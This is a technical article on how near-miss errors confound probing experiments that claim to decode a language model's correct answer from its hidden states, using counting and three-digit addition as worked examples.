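# Confounds in probing experiments when a model's errors are near-misses of the correct answer

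## What a probe measures and what a near-miss error is

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from the internal activity of a larger neural network, which stays fixed. In a language model, the property might be the part of speech of a word, the truth of a statement or a digit of a number. Several studies have trained probes on questions that a model gets wrong and reported that the probe recovers the correct answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looks at trials where a model picked the wrong value from about fifty candidates. A linear probe on the last layer still predicted the right value 73.9% of the time, 37 times chance, and the paper takes this as evidence that the value was "present but not used".

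That conclusion is harder to draw when a model's wrong answers are close to the correct ones, such as 11 for a count of 12 or 745 for a sum of 645. A probe could get the correct answer from the wrong one with little extra information, or work it out from the question, so it could be accurate even if the model had never worked out the answer.

### Hidden states, layers and output scores

Language models of the transformer type read text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, digits or groups of digits) and process it in a stack of layers. At each token position, after each layer, the model holds a vector that is typically a few thousand numbers long. This vector is the hidden state; some papers call it an activation. Each layer adds its own contribution to the vector that reaches it, and the running total goes by the name of the residual stream. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors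 Succeed* (2026) puts the whole path in two formulas, with $L$ for the number of layers:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{block}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad \mathrm{logits} = W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_L).$$

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ maps the last hidden state, after a rescaling step, to one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In the simplest mode of generation, the model outputs the token with the highest logit.

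Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the stream's contents as a combination of the outputs of all earlier components. A later layer can cancel what an earlier one wrote, but need not. The state just before an answer may therefore contain traces of the question, partial results and the coming answer together.

Arithmetic studies usually probe the model's state at the equals sign of a prompt such as "352 + 349 =", where the model produces the first token of its answer. Gemma and Mistral write one digit per token, while Llama 3 writes up to three. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) trained a separate probe for each digit of three-digit sums at this position. In Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, the probes could read only the hundreds digit with high accuracy, and accuracy on the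 units digit stayed below 0.24 in every layer. In Llama-3-8B, they could read all three digits. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) found the same difference in four-layer models, where those that split the result into several tokens held only the next digit to be written. Experiments on models that write digit by digit therefore mostly concern a single digit.

### How researchers train and test a probe

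To train a probe, an experimenter runs the model on many prompts, saves the hidden state $h$ at one position and one layer, and pairs each state with a label $y$. The experimenter then fits the probe on some of the pairs and scores it on the rest. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) does this with 800 three-digit additions and Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. It fits the probe on 70% of the problems, tests it on the other 30%, and repeats this for each of the model's 26 layers. Because the experimenter chooses the label, the same states can be used to train one probe for the correct digit and another, here called the matched probe, for the digit the model wrote.

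Four kinds of probe recur in this literature. A linear probe predicts a number,

$$\hat y = w^\top h + b,$$

which the experimenter rounds to the nearest integer. Ridge regression chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise $\sum_n (y_n - w^\top h_n - b)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, where the second term discourages large weights. A multi-class logistic probe treats the ten digits as ten separate categories, gives each its own weights and picks the highest score:

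$$\hat y = \arg\max_i \,(w_i^\top h + b_i).$$

Training raises the probability of the right category, which comes from exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total.

A circular probe projects the state onto a plane and reads the digit off as an angle,

$$\theta = \mathrm{atan2}(w_1^\top h,\; w_2^\top h), \qquad \hat y = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi},$$

so that 9 sits next to 0. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, fit a version of it by regression: they look for the matrix $P$ that brings $Ph$ closest to the point $(\cos\frac{2\pi y}{10}, \sin\frac{2\pi y}{10})$, then convert the angle of $Ph$ back into a digit. Finally, a small neural network (an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) puts one nonlinear step in the middle:

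$$\hat y = \arg\max_i \,\bigl(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\bigr)_i,$$

where ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. Sun and colleagues gave theirs 512 hidden units.

The choice of probe affects the result. On their addition problems, the linear probe did poorly at every layer while the other three exceeded 90% in late layers, which fits digits arranged around a circle better than digits arranged along a line. The choice also affects what a good score can show, since a more flexible probe can do more of the computation itself. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the usual reason for preferring linear classifiers, that they are simple enough to read what a state encodes without learning the task. This reason is weaker than it sounds for addition, as the example below shows.

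A fair test also needs items that share nothing important with the training items. The same paper splits its data by question, because the states within one chain of reasoning resemble each other. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) holds out whole question templates. The usual score for yes-or-no labels is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

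A high score on such a test means that the label is decodable, i.e. that it can be predicted from the hidden state. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) repeats the standard warning that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. A low score is also only weak evidence that the information is absent. Merin changed a single digit in a word problem and compared the ten resulting states at the last prompt token. Averaged over the states examined, a probe on these differences predicted the digit with an accuracy of at least 0.79 in all four models, so the states did carry information about it. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, reached only 0.12 to 0.27.

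### Near in value and near in digits

The correct answer is the true answer to the question, and the emitted answer is what the model writes. A near-miss error is an emitted answer that is wrong but close to the correct one. Closeness can be measured by value or by how many digits differ, and the two measures can disagree. The numbers 745 and 645 are far apart in value, with a gap of 100, but as close in digits as a wrong answer can be, since only one of the three differs. The gap between 700 and 699 is only 1, but every digit differs. A count of 11 when the correct answer is 12 is close on both measures.

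When language models get a sum wrong, they often get individual digits wrong. Levy and Geva give the example 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, where models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had a single wrong digit.

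Not every arithmetic error is a near miss. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading 2025 models to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long and found two common types of error. In a "close carry" error, the first wrong digit is off by exactly one because the model carried when the column to its right summed to 9 or failed to carry when it summed to 10. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number sideways before adding. Together, the two types account for 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A close carry error leaves the answer only a few edits from the true sum, while misalignment tends to make the whole answer wrong. Researchers who probe on errors should know which type their data contain and measure nearness on the quantity the probe predicts, such as the distance between hundreds digits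 for a probe of the hundreds digit.

### One addition, two candidate digits

In 352 + 349, the units give 2 + 9 = 11, so the units digit is 1 and 1 is carried. The tens give 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so the tens digit is 0 and 1 is carried. The hundreds give 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, and the sum is 701. A model that writes from left to right must write the hundreds digit first. If it misses the carry from the tens, it writes 6 instead of 7.

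Baeumel and colleagues argue that models get by with a shortcut here, looking only one column to the right. That column's digits sum to 9, and whether it produces a carry depends on the column after it, which the shortcut ignores. The carry into the hundreds is then

$$c \in \left\{\left\lfloor \tfrac{5+4+0}{10}\right\rfloor, \left\lfloor \tfrac{5+4+1}{10}\right\rfloor\right\} = \{0, 1\},$$

and the hundreds digit is 6 or 7. On 100 problems of this type Mistral-7B got the hundreds digit right in 77% of cases and Gemma-7B in 81%, against 99% or more wherever one column of lookahead was enough. Such problems are common. With random digits, a column sums to 9 one time in ten.

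Suppose the model emits 6. The correct digit and the emitted digit both come from the pair {6, 7}, and computing 3 + 3 is enough to identify the pair. A single yes-or-no fact distinguishes the two digits. Knowing that 6 is wrong therefore leaves only 7, whereas it would leave nine possibilities if a wrong answer could be any digit.

### Rival explanations for a probe that finds 7

A probe reads the hidden state at the equals sign and outputs 7, but the model then writes 6. This result would be exciting if it meant that the model had computed the correct answer separately. One part of the model would have computed the carry and written 7 into the hidden state, while other parts pushed the output to 6. This is plausible because circuit studies of Llama models, which Bie and colleagues review, found that one sum activates several independent and flawed mechanisms, which could well produce different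 answers.

But the probe may be reading the emitted answer together with a sign that an error is likely, and that sign need not contain any digit. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that long solutions and low confidence already predict mistakes, and that question difficulty also matters. In 352 + 349, a tens column that sums to 9 would be such a sign. The probe also needs the direction of the error, because a wrong 6 could stand for 7 (a missed carry) or for 5 (a carry that should not have happened). A trace of 3 + 3 in the state would indicate 7, because 3 + 3 makes 6 without a carry.

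Or the probe reads the inputs and does part of the sum itself. The inputs are certainly there to read: on bare additions Merin recovered both numbers with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00. Even a logistic probe, with no nonlinear step, could in principle finish the job. Suppose the state holds both numbers in a form that a weighted sum can extract, so that $s = a + b$ is available to the probe, and let the score for digit $i$ be

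$$z_i = i\,s - 50\,i(i+1).$$

Then $z_i - z_{i-1} = s - 100i$, so digit $i$ overtakes digit $i-1$ just as the sum passes $100i$. For $s = 701$ the scores are 2,106 for 6, 2,107 for 7 and 2,008 for 8. The probe outputs 7, with carries accounted for, although the model has supplied only a copy of the question. That copy would have to be very exact, because 7 wins by a margin of only 1, and Levy and Geva could not recover the exact value of a number directly from the states they studied. It is more plausible that the probe adds a little input information to a partly computed result.

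The remaining possibility is that 7 is the runner-up in the model's own output scores. The logit margin between the two digits is

$$m = (u_7 - u_6)^\top\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L),$$

where $u_7$ and $u_6$ are the rows of the unembedding for those tokens. If $m$ is slightly negative and no other digit comes close, anyone who can see the scores can read off 7 without a probe. This happens with facts as well as sums. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024), Llama-3-8B's top-scoring answer to questions drawn from DBpedia, a database of facts, was correct 17.2% of the time, but the correct answer was among the top five 57.9% of the time.

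These explanations can overlap. The model might rank 7 second because some mechanism computed the carry, or because the model narrowed the answer to 6 or 7 and split its probability between them. If those are the only two candidates and the model picks the wrong one, the other must be correct, so ranking 7 second is weak evidence that any mechanism computed the carry.

### Why it matters which explanation is right

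*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines hidden knowledge as the case where a score built from a model's internal states ranks correct answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score built from its output probabilities. It reports an average relative gap of 40% across three models on factual questions. If models hold answers that they do not give, better methods might bring those answers out, but the undisclosed knowledge could also surface unexpectedly, which is a safety concern. Both points depend on the answer being in the model. If a probe adds 352 and 349 itself, it has not shown that the model knows the sum. A better score for the probe also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is withholding knowledge. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with direct answers in two older models and found that most disagreements arose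 where either the probe or the direct answer was uncertain. Confident contradictions were frequent in only one of three datasets.

An error detector only has to flag wrong answers, so one that relies on signs of error can be as useful as one that relies on a stored answer, at least on problems like those it was trained on. Sun and colleagues built one that compares a probe for the correct digit with the matched probe and flags the answer when they disagree; most of their detectors exceeded 90% accuracy. For repairing errors, a calculator would do better than a probe that computes the sum from the inputs, and if the correct answer is a runner-up in the output scores, adjusting those scores may be enough. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a small model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions, although the correct answer to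 half of them was NO. A probe separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.89 for the model's own YES–NO margin, and moving the decision threshold on that margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

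## How correlation between correct and emitted answers limits a probe

A simple counting example shows how little a probe must add to a near-miss answer to get the correct one.

Suppose a model counts the words in a list. The correct count $Y$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 3 to 15. The emitted count $M$ equals $Y$ half the time; otherwise it is one too high or one too low, with equal probability. (The calculations ignore the ends of the range, where a miss could take $M$ to 2 or 16.) *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven chat models over the same range, using 520 lists of common words, 40 of each length. The models counted between 30% and 89% of the lists correctly, and several often replaced an odd count with a nearby even one.

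### Scores of a probe that only repeats the model's answer

The 13 possible counts have a variance of $(13^2-1)/12 = 14$. Let $f = M - Y$ be the model's miss, which has mean 0 and variance ½. Let $P$ be the output of a probe trained to predict $Y$. The usual measure of fit for a numerical prediction is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of }(P-Y)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always outputs the average.

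Suppose the probe has learned only to repeat $M$. It gets the exact count on 50% of all items and on none of the items the model gets wrong, yet its $R^2$ over all items is $1 - 0.5/14 = 0.964$. On the wrong items alone, where every prediction is off by one, $R^2$ is still $1 - 1/14 = 0.929$.

The table compares this probe with three others. One detects when $M$ is wrong but not the direction of the error, so it moves one step up or down at random. Another reads a separate count that is not derived from $M$ and has normally distributed errors with standard deviation 0.71. The last detects both the error and its direction. The accuracies are calculated from rounded outputs and $R^2$ from unrounded ones.

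| What the probe reads | Exact, all items | Exact, wrong items | Within one, all items | $R^2$, all items | $R^2$, wrong items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ only | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0.964 | 0.929 |
| $M$ and whether it is wrong | 75% | 50% | 75% | 0.929 | 0.857 |
| A separate, noisy count | 52% | 52% | 97% | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| $M$, whether it is wrong and in which direction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

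Over all items, a probe that repeats the model's answer $M$ and a probe with its own count have the same $R^2$ and nearly the same exact accuracy. On the items the model got wrong, the first probe never recovers the correct count, while the second recovers it half the time. Yet $R^2$ and within-one accuracy on those items are higher for the first probe.

The reason is that $R^2$ compares the misses with the spread of the correct answers. If a share $p$ of the answers are wrong and each is off by $d$, a probe that repeats them scores

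$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p\,d^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

When counts range from 1 to 5, their variance is only 2, so a probe that is always off by one gets an R² of 0.5. The same probe gets an R² of 0.999 when counts range from 1 to 100.

Correlation has the same weakness. In the worked example, $M$ and $Y$ correlate at $\sqrt{14/14.5} = 0.983$. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, Ait Hou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.997 between the probe's output and the correct count, with an average absolute error of 0.20. The model itself was right on 70.4% of the lists. If its other answers had all been off by one, a probe that repeated the model's answers would have reached a correlation of 0.990. The two probes differ much more in exact accuracy, at 92.3% for the real one and 70.4% for the hypothetical one.

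Other counting studies rely on $R^2$ for their main result. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) reports $R^2$ above 0.99 for models that answered at most 24% of the questions correctly. It concludes that the count is present but the output layer does not read it. The counts in that benchmark were 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12, which have a variance of about 14.5. On Qwen3-8B, a probe on the earliest layer had an $R^2$ of 0.977 over all items but 0.664 on the easy ones. A narrower spread of counts among the easy items could produce this drop even if the probe's errors were no larger.

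A very high $R^2$ can still rule out a probe that only repeats the model's answers. If 76% of answers are off by one in either direction, such a probe gets about 0.95. If the errors all go the same way, the probe's constant term can offset the average error, raising $R^2$ to 0.987. Garcia's best layer reached 0.997, which is too high for either case. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, trained probes on 13 prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15, and also found values above 0.99 in a small Llama model. On longer lists that model's answer settles on 8 whatever the correct count, so repeating it would not produce such a score. But neither result shows that the model holds a second count, because a probe could also reach these values by correcting $M$ or by reading the question.

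### How many bits the emitted answer leaves open

Information theory measures the same thing without reference to any particular probe. Before anyone sees $M$, the uncertainty about $Y$ is $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits. Once $M$ is known, $Y$ equals $M$ with probability ½ and each neighbour with probability ¼, so the remaining uncertainty is

$$H(Y\mid M) = \tfrac12\log_2 2 + 2\cdot\tfrac14\log_2 4 = 1.5 \text{ bits}.$$

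The emitted answer $M$ supplies the other 2.2 bits, mostly because the model's errors are near misses. If the model were still right half the time but its wrong answers were spread evenly over the other twelve counts, $M$ would supply only 0.9 bits and leave 2.8.

A yes-or-no signal of whether $M$ is wrong removes one more bit. Half a bit remains on average, because on the half of the items where $M$ is wrong, the probe must still choose between two neighbours. If the errors always go one way, say one too low, then $Y$ is either $M$ or $M+1$, so only 1 bit remains once $M$ is known, and the yes-or-no signal provides it.

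Real models differ a lot in how often their wrong answers are too low. Among wrong answers on common words, Ait Hou and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 32B was too low in 46% of cases, Gemma 2 27B in 94% and Llama 3.1 70B in 99%. The direction of Llama's errors is therefore almost entirely predictable, but their size is harder to predict because its answers can fall several short on long lists. A signal that the answer is too low would narrow down the correct count without determining it.

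### Rebuilding the correct answer from the emitted one and an error flag

Suppose the hidden state $h$ contains the emitted count $M$ along one direction, so that $u^\top h = M$, and a signed error flag $f$ along another, so that $v^\top h = f$. The flag is 0 when the answer is right, +1 when it is one too high and −1 when it is one too low. A linear probe with weights $u - v$ then outputs $M - f$, which is exactly the correct count $Y$.

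A multi-class probe can do it as well. Let the score for count $k$ be

$$z_k = k(M-f) - \frac{k^2}{2} = \frac{(M-f)^2}{2} - \frac{(k-(M-f))^2}{2}.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every $k$, so the score is highest at $k = M - f$. If the model is about to write 11 for a list of 12, then $M = 11$ and $f = -1$, and the scores are 71.5 for 11, 72 for 12 and 71.5 for 13. Each $z_k$ is a weighted sum of the hidden state plus a constant, so restricting the probe to linear classifiers does not rule this out.

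The accuracy of Sun and colleagues' error detectors rose from near chance in early layers to 90–95% in late ones, which is evidence that hidden states contain some kind of error flag. If all wrong answers were off by the same known amount, adding such a flag to $M$ would recover the correct answer as often as the flag was right.

But the flag might itself depend on a stored correct answer. Any two of $Y$, $M$ and $f$ give the third by addition or subtraction, so if linear probes can decode two of them from a state, they can decode the third as well. Decoding all three therefore doesn't show which two the model computed.

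The difference seems only verbal if the model has a perfectly reliable signed flag, since it then effectively has the correct answer. Such a flag is about as hard to compute as the answer, but an imperfect one can be much easier. On lists of 11 common words, Qwen 2.5 32B was right 5% of the time with an average miss of +0.95, so it nearly always answered 12. At length 15 it was never right, and its average miss was −0.65. A rough estimate of length, together with the model's habits, would predict many of these errors and their direction without an exact count. A probe trained on the same kinds of list can learn those habits from its labels.

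### What overall accuracy implies for the wrong items

Many papers report one accuracy over right and wrong items together. When half the test items are ones that the model got wrong, overall accuracy $A$ is the average of the probe's accuracy on right items and on wrong items. Accuracy on the right items cannot exceed 1, so

$$A = \tfrac12 A_{\text{right}} + \tfrac12 A_{\text{wrong}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A_{\text{wrong}} \ge 2A - 1.$$

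Sun and colleagues balanced their addition problems so that the model answered half of them correctly and half incorrectly. Their better probes were over 90% accurate overall, so they must have found the correct digit in at least 80% of the wrong items. A probe that only repeated the emitted digit would be no more than 50% accurate overall, so repetition cannot explain their result. These figures assume that the random test split was exactly even. If 45% of the test items were wrong, the 80% minimum would fall to 78%.

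For a share $w$ of wrong items the bound becomes

$$A_{\text{wrong}} \ge \frac{A-(1-w)}{w},$$

and it weakens quickly as errors become rare. Before any balancing, Gemma 2 2B got 1.04% of 319,972 sums wrong. On a random sample of those sums, a probe with 99% accuracy would be sure of getting only 4% of the wrong items right. The Qwen 2.5 32B counting data lie in between: a probe accuracy of 92.3% and a model accuracy of 70.4% imply at least 74% on the wrong lists, and the accuracy that Ait Hou and colleagues measured there is 85%.

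The bound limits the probe's accuracy but doesn't identify how the probe reaches its answers. In the worked example, a probe that reads $M$ and an undirected flag can reach at most 75% accuracy, while one that reads $M$ and a signed flag can reach up to 100%. If all the errors are in the same direction, a probe with the undirected flag can also reach up to 100%.

### Collinearity and rare errors

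An experimenter might try to settle the matter by regression, with both $Y$ and $M$ as predictors of some quantity, such as the probe's output or one coordinate of the hidden state. The trouble is that two predictors that rise and fall together leave little data on what each does alone. Statisticians call this collinearity. *Measuring the severity of multi-collinearity in high dimensions* (2022) names the variance inflation factor as its most common measure, the factor by which collinearity multiplies the variance of an estimated coefficient. For predictor $j$ it is

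$$\mathrm{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1-R_j^2},$$

where $R_j^2$ is the fit obtained by predicting $j$ from the other predictors. Here the squared correlation between $Y$ and $M$ is $14/14.5$, so the factor is 29. The experimenter needs 29 times as many items as with uncorrelated predictors to estimate either coefficient equally well.

If the misses do not depend on $Y$, the factor equals $1 + \mathrm{Var}(Y)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$, so a more accurate model makes the problem worse. If the counting model were wrong on 10% of items instead of 50%, the factor would be 141. At the 1.04% error rate of Gemma's sums, it would be about 1,350.

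Ridge regression is the standard response to collinearity, and textbooks such as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) introduce it that way. It makes the coefficients stable without making them correct. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) gives a version of the inflation factor for ridge,

$$\left[(C+\alpha I)^{-1}\,C\,(C+\alpha I)^{-1}\right]_{jj},$$

where $C$ is the correlation matrix of the predictors and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. In the counting example, $\alpha = 0.1$ brings the factor down from 29 to 0.86. But take a quantity that depends on $Y$ alone, with true standardised coefficients of 1 for $Y$ and 0 for $M$. With the same penalty, ridge regression estimates 0.55 and 0.40 on average. Someone reading those coefficients would conclude that the emitted answer mattered almost as much as the correct one.

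The same thing can happen inside a probe. Suppose the hidden state really does contain both counts, along perpendicular directions of equal strength. A ridge probe for $Y$ can take a fraction $a$ of its output from the $Y$ direction and the remaining $1-a$ from the $M$ direction. Its miss on each item is then $(1-a)f$. Let $S$ be the sum of squared misses over the training items, which equals the number of wrong items if all are off by one. Training minimises

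$$(1-a)^2 S + \lambda\left[a^2 + (1-a)^2\right], \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad 1-a = \frac{\lambda}{S+2\lambda}.$$

With no errors in the training data, $S = 0$ and the probe takes half its output from $M$ for any $\lambda > 0$. The penalty alone determines this split, since every $a$ would fit equally well without it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this limiting case, in which a probe for $Y$ and a probe for $M$ are identical, "perfect aliasing". If $\lambda = 1$, six wrong items reduce the share taken from $M$ to one eighth, and 280 reduce it to less than half a percent.

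Six and 280 are realistic numbers of errors. Sun and colleagues trained on 560 sums, which would have included about six errors if they drew the sums at random and about 280 if they split them evenly between right and wrong answers. The assumption that $M$ and $Y$ are equally strong is more doubtful. Ridge regression is sensitive to the scale of its inputs, so if late layers write $M$ more strongly than $Y$, the penalty favours the $M$ direction and the probe needs more errors to learn to ignore it.

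A real hidden state also has far more than two directions. For one of the counting experiments, Garcia used 800 training prompts and a model with 4,096 coordinates per state. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the same situation in genetics, where a study may measure many more genes than patients. With so many coordinates, a probe can fit a few wrong training items through accidental features of those items and still follow $M$ on the rest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns of such spurious correlations.

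Adding wrong items to the training set is therefore worthwhile because it helps a probe tell $Y$ from $M$, but the probe can also use those items to learn when the model tends to err and in which direction.

### The slope test

A more direct check looks at the probe's misses. On test items that played no part in training, the experimenter regresses the probe's miss on the model's miss:

$$P - Y = c + b\,(M - Y) + \text{noise}.$$

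If the probe repeats $M$, its misses are identical to the model's and the slope $b$ is 1. The slope is 0 if the probe reads a separate count, however noisy, because its misses are then unrelated to the model's. The test therefore separates two probes from the earlier table that had the same overall $R^2$. It also flags a probe that detects an error but picks its direction at random. When $M$ is one too high, that probe outputs either $Y$ or $Y+2$, so its average miss is +1, the same as the model's, and its slope is 1 despite 50% exact accuracy on wrong items. A probe that mixes the two counts, as in the ridge calculation, has a slope of $1-a$.

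A slope of 0 rules out a probe that repeats $M$, but not one that corrects $M$ with a signed flag, since that probe outputs $Y$ and its misses are zero. It also doesn't rule out a probe that reads the inputs and computes the answer itself. A slope between 0 and 1 is ambiguous too, because it may reflect the penalty used in training rather than the contents of the hidden state.

The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of wrong items. The estimate's standard error is roughly the scatter of the probe's misses divided by $\sqrt{\sum f^2}$. With 240 test items, half of them off by one, and a scatter of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.05. If only 1% were wrong, it would be about 0.3, too large to tell a slope of 0 from one of ½. If every test item is wrong by the same amount in the same direction, $M - Y$ never varies and the slope cannot be estimated.

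The slope can also mislead when the size of the model's error depends on the correct count. Ridge probes tend to predict values too close to the middle of the range. In the Qwen data of Ait Hou and colleagues, the average prediction was 3.09 for lists of 3 and 14.86 for lists of 15. If a model also undercounts long lists, the probe and the model are both too low on the same items, and the slope is positive even though the probe isn't decoding $M$. Adding $Y$ to the regression as a second predictor removes the linear part of this effect. The slope then measures how the probe's output varies with $M$ among items with the same correct count. For single digits, where 9 and 0 can be neighbours, it is simpler to count how often the probe outputs $Y$, $M$ or neither on the items the model gets wrong.

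*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) introduces formal tests of the same two ideas for predictions made from brain scans. Here, the prediction is the probe's output $P$ and the confounder is $M$. The "full confounder test" checks whether $P$ is independent of $Y$ once $M$ is known, as it would be for a probe that only repeats $M$. The "partial confounder test" checks whether $P$ is independent of $M$ once $Y$ is known, which corresponds to a slope of 0. It repeatedly shuffles the values of $M$ between items in a way that preserves their relation to $Y$, and checks whether $P$ fits the real values better than the shuffled ones. The experimenter doesn't have to retrain the probe.

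The shuffling matters because simpler methods can produce too many false positives. In Spisak's simulations, rank-based partial correlations did so when the data departed even slightly from normal distributions or linear relations. Near-miss errors clearly depart from normality because, for a given $Y$, the emitted count takes only three values and half of the answers share one of them. In the same simulations, with a sample of 1,000, the detection rate was at least 94% for a confounder that explained about 4% of the variance in the predictions. With 100 items, the confounder had to explain about 12% for a detection rate of 75% or more.

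### How neuroscientists separate stimulus from choice

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they record from an animal making a decision. The stimulus and the animal's choice are strongly correlated because the animal is usually right. A neuron that responds only to the choice will therefore appear to respond to the stimulus, just as a probe that reads only $M$ appears to read $Y$.

Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, studied this in monkeys that felt or saw themselves moving forward, slightly to the left or right of straight ahead, and reported the side with an eye movement. For each neuron they fitted the firing rate to both variables,

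$$\mathrm{FR} = \beta_{\text{heading}}\cdot\text{heading} + \beta_{\text{choice}}\cdot\text{choice} + C,$$

with choice coded as +1 for right and −1 for left. They then computed two partial correlations, one between firing rate and heading given the choice, the other between firing rate and choice given the heading. In terms of the counting example, the first is

$$r_{PY\cdot M} = \frac{r_{PY} - r_{PM}\,r_{YM}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{PM}^2)(1-r_{YM}^2)}},$$

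with the probe's output in place of the firing rate, the correct count in place of the heading and the emitted count in place of the choice. A probe that reads $M$ with a little random noise correlates with $Y$ at about 0.98, but its partial correlation with $Y$ given $M$ is 0.

Neurons in the two brain areas appeared to respond similarly to heading until the method separated heading signals from choice signals. Choice signals then dominated in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), and heading signals dominated in the dorsal medial superior temporal area. Some VIP neurons fired more for leftward headings and also more for rightward choices, and in several of these the choice signal was strong enough to make the neuron appear to prefer rightward headings. Earlier experiments had found that inactivating VIP did not impair the animals' judgements, which fits the view that its choice signals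 are feedback from a decision made elsewhere.

Zaidel and colleagues also checked their results against responses to heading that they had measured in some neurons while the monkey fixated a point and made no choice. These responses predicted the partial correlations with heading in both areas and for both kinds of motion, but predicted the partial correlations with choice in only one of the four combinations of area and motion. A comparable check on a language model would be to record hidden states for the same lists in prompts that do not ask for a count.

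Partial correlation assumes linear relationships, so if the true response to heading is curved, part of it can look like an effect of choice, though a more flexible model gave much the same results here. Partial correlation also discards any variation that both variables could explain, which is most of the variation when errors are near-misses. The method is still used, for example in *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making*, which applies the same pair of partial correlations to neurons in a neighbouring area.

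Near straight ahead, the monkeys chose left on some trials and right on others for the same heading, which makes it possible to separate heading from choice. A language model's answers may not vary in this way. Qwen 2.5 32B answered 12 to almost every list of 11 common words. Because $M$ hardly varies among those lists, we cannot use regression, shuffling or partial correlation to determine whether a probe that outputs 11 has read a correct count or has learned to subtract one from the 12 that the model gives for these lists.

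## Decoding the correct sum when a model adds wrongly

A fixed correction works less well for sums than for word counts, where subtracting one from the model's answer was sometimes enough. When a model writes 7 as the first digit of a sum, the correct digit may be 6, 7 or 8, depending on the numbers being added. Sun and colleagues trained probes on such sums and recovered the correct digit in most cases where the model wrote a wrong one. It is less clear that the model had computed that digit, because addition errors follow a pattern that a probe can exploit.

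### The experiment with Gemma 2 2B

Sun and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B pairs of three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000. The prompt contained two solved examples and an instruction to answer in the form "x+y=z". They trained probes to predict the hundreds digit, which Gemma writes first, from the model's state at the equals sign.

To get a set in which half of the hundreds digits were wrong, Sun and colleagues ran the model on nearly all of the 320,400 sums in this range and picked 100 for each hundreds digit from 2 to 9 that the model output. They trained on 560 of these and tested on 240.

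In the last four or five layers, the circular, logistic and MLP probes reached about 92% accuracy on the emitted digit. Probes for the correct digit improved similarly with depth and ended above 90%. With 240 test items, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the experiment cannot show which digit is easier to decode. The 92% figure also does not measure how much information about the emitted digit the state contains. If Gemma always outputs its top-scoring token, its unembedding matrix recovers the emitted digit from the last layer without error, while a probe trained on only 560 examples still misses about one digit in twelve.

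Besides the error detectors that compare two probes, Sun and colleagues trained an MLP to predict directly whether the answer was right. The best detector reached 95.4%, or 94.6% when the prompt contained no solved examples. Results were similar for the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3, for mixed additions and subtractions, and for numbers of up to five digits.

Sun and colleagues write in their abstract that simple probes decode the correct answer "regardless of whether the model's output is correct". The abstract is the same in the July preprint and the version they published at EMNLP in November 2025.

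### Which sums go wrong

An accuracy above 90% on a test set where half the model's answers are wrong rules out a probe that only repeats the emitted digit. It also rules out a probe that combines that digit with an error flag that doesn't indicate direction, provided the errors are off by one and equally often too high and too low. Such a probe could correct a wrong 2 to 3 and a wrong 9 to 8, but it would have to guess the direction for the six digits in between, so its overall accuracy could not exceed 81%.

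The probe could still be recovering the correct digit from the emitted digit plus an error signal with a known direction, so the size and direction of the errors matter. Sun and colleagues report neither for the hundreds digit, but they do report which digits were wrong. Of Gemma's 3,329 wrong sums, all but one had a wrong hundreds digit, 2,203 (66%) had a wrong tens digit and 537 (16%) had a wrong units digit. So between 589 and 1,126 answers had only the hundreds digit wrong and missed by an exact multiple of 100.

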